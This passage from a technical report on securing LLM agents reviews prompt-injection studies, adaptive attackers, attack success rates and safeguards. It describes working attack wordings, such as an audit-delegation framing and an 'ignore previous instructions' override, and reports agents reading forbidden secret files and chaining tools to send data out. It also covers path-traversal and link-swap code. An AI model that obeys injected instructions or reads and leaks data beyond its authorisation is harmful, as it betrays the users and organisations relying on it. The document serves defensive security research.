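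Ananto and colleagues say they reproduced the behaviour on six orchestrators: LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit 2.0, AutoGen, Strands Agents and CrewAI. If the text is converted into a tool call before it reaches the orchestrator, this is unsurprising, because any orchestrator that runs well-formed calls would run this one. If all six used the same model and server, the reproductions are closer to one result about that server than to six independent results.

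The transcript also doesn't clearly show whether the model was persuaded to make the call or only repeated it, because a chosen call and a copied call could be the same string in this setup. The model refused the first wording and the attack needed a second, so some persuasion was probably involved. The user typed the request here, but it could presumably come from a document too, since people often want a summary to quote its source.

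Even if these doubts are justified, nothing between the model's output and the tool checked whether the call should run. Ananto and colleagues reported the missing check to LangGraph's maintainers.

### Four outcomes that "attack success" can mean

Whether an attack on an agent "succeeded" depends on where a study stops counting. At least four different events go by that name:

| Outcome | In the office assistant | Where a developer would find it |
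|---|---|---|
| Call proposed | the model's reply contains a `send_email` call | the last assistant message |
| Tool run | `ToolNode` executes the function | the tool's own log, and usually a tool message |
| Side effect | the mail server accepts the message | the mail server's log |
| Secret disclosed | payroll data reaches somebody who may not see it | the sent email, the final reply, or wherever else the data went |

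Some tool calls, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the graph. A model can also disclose a secret without calling a tool, by repeating confidential text that is already in the message list.

In the default LangGraph loop, the first two outcomes nearly coincide unless an approval step separates them. In E4, another of Lazer and colleagues' experiments, the LangChain agent adopted an injected instruction to run shell commands, but an approval step they had configured interrupted the run before any command executed. Lazer and colleagues scored the attack as a failure because they count only executed commands, though a study that counts proposed calls would score it as a success.

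Kurakin and colleagues score one model reply and never execute the tool it proposes to call. In the Repeat-After-Me transcript, a tool does run, but it is a dummy that could not have had any side effect.

#### A secret file read but not disclosed

E1 and E2 record tool runs and disclosure separately. Like the office assistant, the agent has to summarise a project status report. It has a summarising tool and `read_secret_file`, which the task doesn't need. The protected file contains a canary, a unique string whose appearance in the final reply would show a leak. Safety instructions forbid disclosing confidential files and using sensitive tools unnecessarily. In E1 the malicious instruction is in the user's request, while in E2 it's in the retrieved document and the request is harmless.

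Lazer and colleagues tried four wordings:

- a plain order to ignore previous instructions;
- a separator that makes the following text look like a new task;
- a claim to be a system update from the developer;
- an audit or delegation request that presents the secret file as necessary for a complete summary.

The first three failed in every framework. With the audit wording, the agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw ran `read_secret_file`, but AutoGen's agent didn't. No agent put the canary in its final reply. The results were the same for E1 and E2.

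The wording that worked extends the user's task, which fits what Kurakin and colleagues saw in their best attacker. The other three are familiar tricks, and even gpt-4o-mini resisted them. AutoGen's result is harder to interpret. The model was the same throughout, so the difference could come from AutoGen's prompts or its routing. It could also be chance, since the number of runs isn't given.

The secret may also have been exposed despite the "no disclosure" result. Once the tool had run, the next call would normally have sent the secret to the model provider, and any checkpointer would have saved it. An agent that also had `send_email` could have emailed the file without mentioning the canary in its reply. For anyone deciding which tools to give an agent, the unauthorized tool run therefore matters more than the lack of disclosure.

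E1 is also a clear counterexample to the argument from schema to trust. The attacker in E1 is the user, so an agent that reads the secret file is following the user's instruction.

### How often fixed attacks work

Early tests used prewritten attacks. The best known is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as a test in which an agent uses tools to do a simple task, and one of the tool results contains a fixed attack with an openly malicious goal. By mid-2025 such attacks no longer worked on new frontier models, so AgentDojo was nearly useless for comparing those models. The models might still be vulnerable to new attacks.

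Benchmark builders responded with stronger fixed attacks. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, draws on a competition in which people attacked frontier models by hand. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked across several models. In each, the attacker aims to cause irreversible harm, such as by stealing private data or moving money.

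Anthropic used this benchmark in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The card gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
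| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

For a single attempt, the figures are 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran these tests, and its models came out ahead. It tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public interfaces, which may have had some. That difference would, if anything, favour the competitors. But Anthropic could have trained Claude with this kind of attack in mind, and the benchmark can't show whether the advantage extends to other kinds.

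Repeated attempts change these figures a lot. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a weak and very small open model, by having it summarise text that contained an injected, harmless tool call. An attempt counted as a success if the model emitted the call with the attacker's text in its arguments. An attacker who knew the best type of attack succeeded about 50% of the time per attempt. The estimated chance of at least one success was 86.1% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. A warning in the prompt lowered the single-attempt rate only to 46% and the ten-attempt figure only to 99.4%.

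For stronger models, the formula overestimates the risk from repeated attempts. A 3.1% chance per attempt would give GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 38% over 15 independent attempts, nearly twice the reported 20.0%. This is probably because attacks succeed often in some scenarios and almost never in others. An application that resembles one of the more vulnerable scenarios may therefore be at high risk even when the average is low.

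*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, reports higher rates across a wider range of models. An AI judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check found 15.4%. These are shares of runs, so they aren't comparable with a rate of success within 15 attempts. Newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. By the AI judge's count, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, against 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

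### Attackers that revise their text

An adaptive attacker watches how the agent responds and rewrites the injected text until it works or the attempts run out. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures how much this raises the success rate against agents that use web pages. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded against seven agents 0.49% to 4.00% of the time. When the attacker started from the same text and had up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

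Here too, the results depend on what counts as success. Some attacks tried only to change the agent's answer, while others tried to cause a side effect, meaning a change in the application. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 40.57% of the answer goals but only 7.90% of the side-effect goals. The figures were 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, and 96.86% and 83.51% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a developer worried about unwanted emails, the second figure in each pair is the relevant one.

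Kurakin and colleagues built the strongest attacker among these studies. It consists of 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two, that search for a working injection in parallel. They start from strategies that worked on an older Gemini model, share notes and compare their best attempts on a leaderboard. Each agent can test 20 candidates, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario.

The target faces 100 synthetic scenarios, drawn from a pool of 249 tools in 53 subject areas. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an unrelated tool call that the attacker wants, and the injected text goes into the last tool result. In one example, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to record a set of vital signs. The table converts the study's resistance rates into success rates for the attacker:

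| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

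No attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in the first column, but attacks succeeded in a third of the scenarios in the last. A developer who tests an agent with a weak attacker could easily see the zero and stop testing. Every attacker succeeded against the three open-weight models at the bottom, which anyone can download and run. This matters for LangGraph because it lets developers use any model.

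Two other variations made the attacker stronger. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised its success rate against Gemini 4 Argon from 0% to 8% within 150 queries when it could read the target's reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, starting with an empty collection of strategies, succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95% of scenarios when it could add each successful strategy to the collection, and in 65% when it could not. An attacker who breaks one application may therefore learn strategies that help break the next.

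#### Whether a harmless call should count

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals for their attacks, such as recording somebody's vital signs. If a model refuses to delete a mailbox, it may do so because it knows deletion is harmful, so the refusal is little evidence of whether the model follows instructions in tool results. They add that harmless steps can combine into a harmful whole, as when the routine steps of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals together amount to ransomware.

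This reasoning fits helper tools well, since a call to `encode_text` looks harmless in any context. But the 34% doesn't measure the chance of a damaging attack on Gemini 4 Argon, because the test had no harmful goals and the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model. Google's figures for the Gray Swan attacks, which have harmful goals and come from earlier targets, are below 1% for recent Gemini models. The two results are compatible because the tests differ in goal, attacker and number of tries.

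Real attackers also have fewer chances to practise. Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 card that they usually don't know the target system and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. The contractor who edits the status report may get only one try and can't see the message list. But a determined one could build a similar assistant from the same open-source framework, rent the same model and practise on it. It is uncertain how well those attacks would transfer to the real target, but *BrowseSafe++* found that attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 27.73% of tasks, though it optimised the attacks separately for each agent.

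#### What published defences withstand

Adaptive attacks have also broken defences that looked strong in their authors' own tests. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite attacks against twelve published defences, which raised the attack success rates from near zero to above 90%. The summary by Kurakin and colleagues does not give the number of attempts, so it is unclear how much work this took. Wen and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model by trial and error. Its injections got past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both of which had been trained to prioritise some instructions over others.

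In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's external protections on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with GLM-5.3 as the attacker. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2 of the 80. Their own method succeeded in 6 (7.5%), with 25 queries per scenario. In the main experiment, attacks on the same model without those protections succeeded in 83% or more of the scenarios. The difference can't be attributed to the protections alone, because the smaller test also used a different attacker, far fewer queries and harmful goals.

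Anthropic's results for adaptive attacks are lower, and they improved quickly in 2026. VentureBeat reported from the February system card that, in a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the figure rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and the computer-use test in the July card also had 14. In that test, 200 attempts per scenario broke Opus 5 in only one scenario. If the two tests used the same scenarios, which the matching numbers suggest but don't prove, that's a very large improvement in five months.

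Anthropic tested coding with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, making 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on earlier models and then transferred it to the new ones, so it didn't adapt to Opus 5. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Shade test on another developer's model, notes that the attacker was trained against Claude models and advises caution in comparing models. Anthropic's adaptive tests cover only Claude, and Kurakin and colleagues tested no Claude model, so the two sets of results can't be used to rank Claude against Gemini.

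Safeguards outside the model lowered most of these rates. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes, Opus 5 failed in 4 scenarios instead of 13. For browser use, an earlier Anthropic post gives rates of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment.

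The July card includes a newer browser test in which professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios and Opus 4.8 in 81. Anthropic then switched on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call after the model has proposed it. With auto mode on, Opus 5 failed in none and Opus 4.8 in one.

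Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, by the usual rule of thumb. It is also unclear from the card whether the red-teamers could tune their attacks against auto mode. Still, Opus 4.8 went from 81 broken scenarios to one without any change to the model. Most of that protection came from code that could stop an injection before the model acted on it, or block a proposed call before it ran.

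## What a helper tool promises and what its code enforces

An injected call that gets past the model and any safeguards around it still has to go through the tool's own code. For `read_file`, that code receives a string called `path`. The schema requires only a string, so it accepts both `status.txt` and `../private/payroll.txt`. The tool's description says that the function reads text files from the project folder, which implies that it reads no others.

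A tool's contract is the set of limits that its description implies. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, make nearly the same distinction for tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to any agent that connects to them. They treat the name and schema as the syntax of a call, and the description as its "semantic contract", which covers when to use the tool, what its inputs mean and what effects it has.

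Two arguments of the same type can have different contracts. "A path within the workspace" rules out every file elsewhere on the disk. "A web address" rules out addresses that begin with `file:`, which open local files, and probably also addresses inside the company's network. A stricter schema can enforce some of these limits, for instance by listing the permitted values, but it can't determine where a path leads on a particular disk.

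Software doesn't always check even the form of its input. *MCPGuard* (2026) sent malformed values to 32 public MCP servers from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted two malformed values in the opening exchange. Of the 21 that supported requests for a named resource, 15 explicitly rejected a malformed identifier, five looked it up and found nothing, and one accepted it.

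### Four versions of `read_file`

Suppose the project folder is `/srv/project` and the payroll file is in `/srv/private`. The shortest version of the tool accepts any path:

```python
def read_file(path: str) -> str:
    """Read a text file from the project folder."""
    return open(path).read()
```

The docstring mentions the folder, but the code doesn't restrict reads to it. If the program starts in `/srv/project`, every ordinary request works and a developer's tests pass. But a request can also use path traversal, such as `../private/payroll.txt`, to read files outside the project, because `..` means the folder above. The full path `/srv/private/payroll.txt` works too. The only remaining limit is what the operating system lets the program's account read.

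A developer might then check the path's text:

```python
    if path.startswith("/") or ".." in path:
        raise ValueError("outside the project folder")
    return open(f"{ROOT}/{path}").read()
```

This check stops both requests, along with a few harmless ones such as `draft..txt`. It doesn't stop a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that points to another path. If `latest.txt` is a link to the payroll file, its name passes the check and `open` follows the link. An attacker may not need an account on the machine to plant the link, since an unpacked archive or a cloned code repository can contain one.

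The next version works out where the path leads before it decides:

```python
    full = (ROOT / path).resolve()
    if not full.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise ValueError("outside the project folder")
    return full.read_text()
```

`resolve()` removes every `..` and follows every link, and `ROOT` holds the folder's own resolved path. The comparison has to use whole folder names, because checking only whether the string starts with `/srv/project` would also accept `/srv/project-old`. This version blocks traversal, absolute paths and links that already lead outside the folder.

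The function still checks the path and reads the file in two separate operations, and the disk can change between them. Somebody who can write to the folder could replace the resolved file with a link to the payroll file after the check. Redirecting `latest.txt` at that point wouldn't help an attacker, because the function opens the resolved path. It would be enough to defeat code that checks the resolved path but opens the original one, so that code is easier to attack.

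To close the gap, the operation that opens the file has to do the checking:

```python
    p = PurePosixPath(path)
    if p.is_absolute() or not p.parts or ".." in p.parts:
        raise ValueError("outside the project folder")
    fd = os.open(ROOT, os.O_RDONLY)
    for part in p.parts:
        new = os.open(part, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW, dir_fd=fd)
        os.close(fd)
        fd = new
    with open(fd) as f:
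        return f.read()
```

This works on Linux and macOS. `fd` is a file descriptor, a number that stands for a file or folder the program has already opened. It keeps referring to the same object even if somebody changes the path afterwards. The function opens the project folder and then goes down one name at a time, and `O_NOFOLLOW` makes each step fail if the name is a link, even a harmless one. Linux's `openat2` system call can permit links that stay inside the folder. Production code would also close the descriptor when a step fails.

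| Request | Any path | Check on the text | Check on the resolved path | Check at opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../private/payroll.txt` | reads it | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `/srv/private/payroll.txt` | reads it | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| a link in the folder that leads outside | reads it | reads it | blocks | blocks |
| a file that becomes such a link between check and read | reads it | reads it | reads it | blocks |

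None of the four versions detects a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file and looks like any other file. They also don't distinguish between users. If somebody saves the payroll file in the project folder, the contract allows any employee using the tool to read it, even one who has no right to see it.

### Traversal and link swaps in four frameworks

Lazer and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the versions of LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw they had used in their memory experiments. In E7, the agent processes an audit package whose manifest lists the files to fetch. Two entries are legitimate attachments, and a third uses `..` to reach a file of customer credentials outside the job's folder. The attack failed in all four frameworks, and the agents still processed the legitimate attachments. The LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen setups checked the resolved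 path, while OpenClaw ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files a program can reach.

In E6, the agent has to read a report through a symbolic link. The link points to a harmless file when the code validates it, but to a private file outside the permitted folder by the time the agent reads it. This defeated all four setups. Security engineers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use".

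Each setup stored the result of the path check, but the disk could still change before the file was read, which helps explain the failure. The LangChain version kept the approval in the tool's own state, and the LangGraph version kept it in the graph state. In AutoGen, one agent validated the path and passed a record to another agent, which read the file. Splitting the work like this seems natural in an agent graph, but it gives an attacker more time between the check and the read. In a single function the attacker might have microseconds, whereas two nodes can have a model call between them, or a pause for approval that lasts overnight.

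E6 shows that a link swap works at the right moment, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get the timing right. It also doesn't show that a swap can get through an active sandbox. Lazer and colleagues describe the sandbox as part of the protected OpenClaw setup in E7, but for E6 they say only that isolation depends on OpenClaw's configuration. Despite the result in E7, a LangGraph developer who writes the shortest version of `read_file` gets no path check from the framework.

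### Early LangChain helpers that ran code

Two early LangChain helpers had a much wider gap between what they promised and what their code enforced. Both were chains, LangChain's name at the time for a fixed sequence of steps around a model. `LLMMathChain` was described as a calculator, but it answered arithmetic questions by having a model translate them into Python, which the chain then ran. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record of the flaw, an attacker could use prompt injection to run arbitrary code through Python's `exec` function in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131.

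NVIDIA, whose security team also found the flaw, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists the exploit as fixed in version 0.0.141. LangChain replaced the Python interpreter in this chain with `numexpr`, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. This brought the code much closer to what the tool promises, although `numexpr` later needed a fix because some inputs could run code.

`PALChain` was harder to repair because it had a model write a small program to solve a word problem and then ran that program, which a calculator library couldn't do. LangChain's first fix prohibited certain constructs in the program, but GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes a bypass that uses an import the fix didn't prohibit. Like the text check on a path, a list of forbidden constructs has to anticipate every way of writing what it forbids.

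By then `PALChain` was in `langchain-experimental`, a separate package for experimental code. CIRCL's *PYSEC-2023-194* (2023) lists 0.0.15 as the version that fixed the bypass. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024) gives this flaw a score of 9.8 as well. The same alert covers a LangChain flaw that let a crawl of an outside website continue into internal servers. This is another example of the "web address" problem, which security engineers call server-side request forgery.

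### Testing tools against their own descriptions

The LangChain flaws are old, but the mismatch behind them is still common in tools published for agents. Ananto and colleagues, whose Repeat-After-Me attack appeared in the previous section, built a fuzzer called ToFu to look for this mismatch. A fuzzer runs other software on thousands of altered inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, so they are of little use here, because a tool can return the payroll file without crashing.

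ToFu therefore derives its tests from the descriptions that tools already provide for the model:

1. GPT-4.1 reads a tool's name, description and schema and selects from a library of 74 checks, about three per tool on average. An argument described as a file path might get a traversal check, for example. For many of the checks, GPT-4.1 also notes whether the tool should reject a bad input or may return something harmless, such as an empty list.
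2. GPT-4.1 writes about 11 starting inputs that fit the schema, using a bank of known attack strings.
3. The fuzzer runs the tool for 60 seconds, changing the inputs as it goes and favouring those that reach new parts of the code.
4. Fixed code decides whether the tool broke its contract. For Python tools, it can record which files the tool opened and which addresses it contacted. For other tools, it looks for inputs that a check classes as hostile but the tool accepted.

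GPT-4.1 doesn't judge the results, so it can't invent a finding, though it can leave out a check that would have found something.

#### A screenshot tool that shows local files

One of the tools takes a web address and returns a picture of the page. Its documentation describes the argument as "The URL of the webpage to screenshot", but its schema calls for a string, and its code checks only that the string parses as an address. When ToFu supplied a `file:` address, the tool returned a picture of a file on the server's disk. When given a folder, it returned a picture of the folder's contents. Ananto and colleagues repeated the call by hand and got the same result.

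This is a violation only because of the word "webpage". LangChain's tool messages can carry images, so an agent with this tool could pass such a picture to its model. A filter that searches the text of tool results for passwords would presumably miss a password in a picture.

#### What the 253 bugs amount to

Ananto and colleagues took servers from a public catalogue, kept projects with at least ten GitHub stars, and ended up with 273 servers on which at least one tool call succeeded. These servers contain 3,405 tools. ToFu flagged 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, dismissed 103 as not vulnerable, and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs on 118 servers.

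They also count 343 affected tools, more than 253 because one bug can affect several tools, for instance when they share a faulty function. On one WordPress server, 13 reports stemmed from a single bug. The 343 tools are 10% of the 3,405, but many of the 3,405 never ran, often because they needed an account or a database. In three repeat runs on the same servers, ToFu executed about 1,500 tools. The 343 affected tools are about 23% of that number, but the comparison is rough because the main results combine several runs.

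| Class of bug | Verified bugs | What the tool does with a hostile argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | returns markup from the argument unchanged, which matters if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | reads or writes a file without confining the path |
| Log injection | 58 | copies line breaks into a log, which can create fake entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | connects to an address the caller chose, including internal ones |
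| Data exfiltration | 5 | reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call |
| Command injection | 3 | passes the argument to the system as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | leaves a file behind after the call |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 bugs, or 68%. They don't usually give an attacker access to anything, though a fake log entry could mislead somebody investigating an unexpected email. Another 79 bugs, about 31%, belong to classes that can expose files, internal services or the machine itself.

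Some of those 79 are also debatable. Many of the path traversal findings come from note stores and media converters that open whatever file the caller names. This breaks a tool's contract only if its description implied that access was limited to a folder, but ToFu takes the permitted folder from its own configuration, not from the description. The manual review was meant to filter out tools that were working as intended, but it involved judgement.

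Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same servers, including static code scanners and a code review by Claude Sonnet 5. At least one of these also flagged 110 of the 118 servers that ToFu flagged, and ToFu alone flagged the other eight. The other tools often flagged different problems, and the researchers didn't verify all of those reports, so the overlap doesn't independently confirm the bugs ToFu reported.

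Testing a tool against its contract can miss dangers that the contract allows. Another analyser had an agent print a system file using a tool that runs AppleScript, the Mac's scripting language, and counted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without an alert, because running scripts is the tool's stated purpose. The tool has no bug by that standard, though it may be the most dangerous one on the server. A developer can reduce that danger only by offering a narrower tool.

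#### Removing parts of ToFu

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system at a time to measure what it contributes. These counts are candidates that nobody had reviewed by hand, so they are higher than the verified figures:

| Configuration | All candidates | Path traversal | Request forgery | Command injection | Reflected output and log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, first of three runs | 436 | 100 | 38 | 4 | 287 |
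| Starting inputs not written by GPT-4.1 | 396 | 91 | 43 | 2 | 257 |
| Checks not selected by GPT-4.1 | 311 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 301 |
| Neither of these uses of GPT-4.1 | 293 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 289 |
| No starting inputs | 244 | 1 | 42 | 2 | 195 |

Ananto and colleagues point out that ToFu still finds about two thirds of its bugs without GPT-4.1, but 289 of the 293 remaining candidates are reflected output or log injection. ToFu finds no path traversal when GPT-4.1 isn't used to work out from the descriptions which checks apply. This is good evidence that the most important limits are in the descriptions, not the schemas.

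Running all 74 checks on every tool isn't a good substitute for having GPT-4.1 select them. It more than doubled the number of reports, and on tools that only this configuration flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. But it also found 13 real bugs that the normal configuration had missed. Five were on a JavaScript server, for which GPT-4.1 had selected a Python-only check.

A clean result from ToFu is also weaker evidence than it may look. The three complete runs produced similar numbers of candidates, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three. ToFu tests single calls, so it misses bugs that need a sequence of them, and it doesn't detect file-system races like the one in E6.

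Testing such tools is also risky. During the study, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it hadn't started, and a third launched processes without limit. The researchers ran the fuzzers in a sandbox partly for this reason.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A developer could make the description of the shortest `read_file` accurate by changing only its docstring to "Read any file on this computer", but the tool would be just as dangerous. An accurate description still matters because the model uses it to select tools, and the developer may rely on it when deciding which calls need approval.

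To measure how often tool descriptions are wrong, Shi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python MCP servers with their code. Because a model's answer can depend on a question's wording, they asked once whether the description and code were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, then used another query to settle disagreements. This flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description, possibly because their developers didn't know that the Python MCP library takes it from the docstring.

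To check these results, the researchers reviewed 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. Eight of the flagged tools had been flagged wrongly, and five of the unflagged ones were inconsistent. If those error rates hold for all 17,030 tools that could be compared, the method missed roughly 380 cases and the true share is nearer 13%. That estimate rests on only five missed cases, so it could be far off.

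Not all of these mismatches are dangerous. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that claims more than the tool can do, which may only make a task fail. Undeclared side effects account for 24.8%. Some individual cases are much worse:

- A tool for submitting orders to a currency exchange promises that the user will have to approve each one, but its code submits the order immediately.
- A database tool described as running queries "safely" runs any command it receives and saves the changes.
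- A tool described as echoing a message adds a secret key from the server's settings to the reply.
- A tool that claims to convert local PDF files uploads them to an outside service.

The missing approval step is especially risky for an agent graph because a developer who reads that description could reasonably leave out an `interrupt()`, and then nobody would confirm the order. A more careful system prompt wouldn't help, because the model has the same false description and can't inspect the code.

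These mismatches can arise without an attacker, often because the description wasn't updated when the code changed or because the developer described a feature before building it. Shi and colleagues distinguish them from tool poisoning, in which somebody puts instructions for the model into a tool's description. A poisoned tool's code may match its description exactly, so comparing the two could miss the attack.

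### What error messages give away

A contract also covers failed calls, which developers tend to give less attention. If the assistant passes a misspelled filename, Python's error message contains the path the function tried to open, which may include a customer's name or the server's directory layout. A database error can contain table names or part of a query. A handler that copies every exception into a tool message, as in LangChain's example, puts all of this into the model's input and usually into a checkpoint.

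With the shortest `read_file`, the difference between "no such file" and "permission denied" can also reveal whether a private file exists, even though neither error returns its contents. The version that checks the resolved path avoids this by giving the same refusal for everything outside the folder. The contractor can't read these messages directly, but the model may follow injected instructions to try another path after a failure or to include the error in its reply.

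ToFu checks error text for secrets, and this check flagged no tools in the first complete run. That's only mildly reassuring, because the test servers mostly had no real passwords or accounts to reveal, and a folder layout may not count as a secret.

A model needs some detail to correct its mistakes. For a misspelled name, `read_file` could return "No file called `statsu.txt` in the project folder", which repeats only what the caller supplied and what is already in the tool's description. The full exception can go to a log outside the graph state, with line breaks escaped so that a hostile file name can't create fake entries.

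## Authority passed along chains of tools and agents

A `read_file` function that checks each path as it opens the file can still expose a file to the wrong person. Suppose the project folder also contains `budget.txt`, which lists each team member's pay. The manager may read this file, but the contractor may not. The contractor can edit `status.txt`, however, and adds a paragraph saying that the summary must go to an outside accountant along with the budget figures. If the model follows this instruction, `read_file` opens a file in the permitted folder and `send_email` sends a well-formed message, so the pay figures leave the company even though both functions satisfy their contracts.

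Security engineers call the assistant in this story a confused deputy, a component that has legitimate access and uses it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which described a compiler with permission to write to the folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

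The Pydantic AI flaw that let clients name files that the server would fetch using its own account is a modern example of the confused deputy problem. As with the compiler, the attacker chose only a file name. In an agent, the attacker's text can also affect which operation the deputy carries out.

If each tool ran with the rights of the person using the assistant, an employee couldn't read a colleague's payroll record through it. This wouldn't stop the contractor, because the person using the assistant is the manager, who is allowed to read `budget.txt`.

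### Tracing paths through the office assistant

Permission to use `read_file` and `send_email` doesn't determine whether an agent may email the contents of `budget.txt` to an outside address. A developer can find the tool sequences that raise this question by drawing an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output can fill one of the second tool's arguments.

Going by types alone, the drawing is useless. Every argument in the office assistant is a string, and so, presumably, is every output, so each tool connects to all the others. It helps more to draw an arrow only where the output can carry the contents of a file. The table shows which argument would receive them:

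| Output of | `summarise_document` | `encode_text` | `write_report` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | text | text | body | body |
| `summarise_document` | – | text | body | body |
| `encode_text` | text | – | body | body |

If `write_report` and `send_email` return only a confirmation, no arrows leave them, and ten arrows remain. Five routes then lead from `read_file` to `send_email` without using a tool twice: one direct, one through a summary, one through Base64, and two through both, one for each order. Summarising Base64 text would probably destroy the figures, but the other four routes are usable. If an outsider can open the shared folder, another five routes end at `write_report`, without an email.

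Blocking the direct arrow therefore achieves little. A filter that searches outgoing emails for lines from `budget.txt` would catch a plain copy but miss the Base64 version and probably a paraphrase. `encode_text` can therefore defeat the filter even though the tool has no access of its own.

Each arrow in the graph can also look acceptable when the full path is not. The manager may want a summary of a file every day and often email summaries to clients, yet be forbidden to send a summary of that file to a particular client.

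With n tools there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools, which makes 20 for five tools and 132 for twelve. A developer never has to examine more pairs than this to find all the arrows, because every longer chain is made of such pairs. The number of pairs doesn't measure risk, though. An agent with only `read_file` and `send_email` has two pairs, and one of them is enough to leak a file, while twelve tools that look up public train times have 132 pairs and no private data to leak.

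The drawing also leaves some things out. A tool's output can become its own next input, as when one file contains the path of the next file to read. `read_file` can read a saved report in another conversation if it shares a folder with the tool that saves reports. All the text passes through the model, which can shorten or encode it without any tool, though less reliably than a function would.

Lazer and colleagues tested a similar chain in E3. The legitimate request was to summarise a deployment report, but a malicious instruction told the agent to read a local secret, encode it and write the result to an output report. The task authorised only the summary, but the agent had tools for the other steps. In all four frameworks, the agent read the secret. The encoding and writing steps varied between implementations, and the results don't show which frameworks completed the chain.

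E3 is weaker evidence about tool composition than it first appears, because reading the secret was already forbidden. The attack therefore counted as a success at the first step, before any output had passed from one tool to another. A cleaner test would let the agent read the file and use the channel, and forbid only combining the two. E3 still adds to E1 and E2, because AutoGen's agent read the secret file in E3 but not in the other two. Lazer and colleagues report no protected version of E3.

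### A hostile tool among ordinary ones

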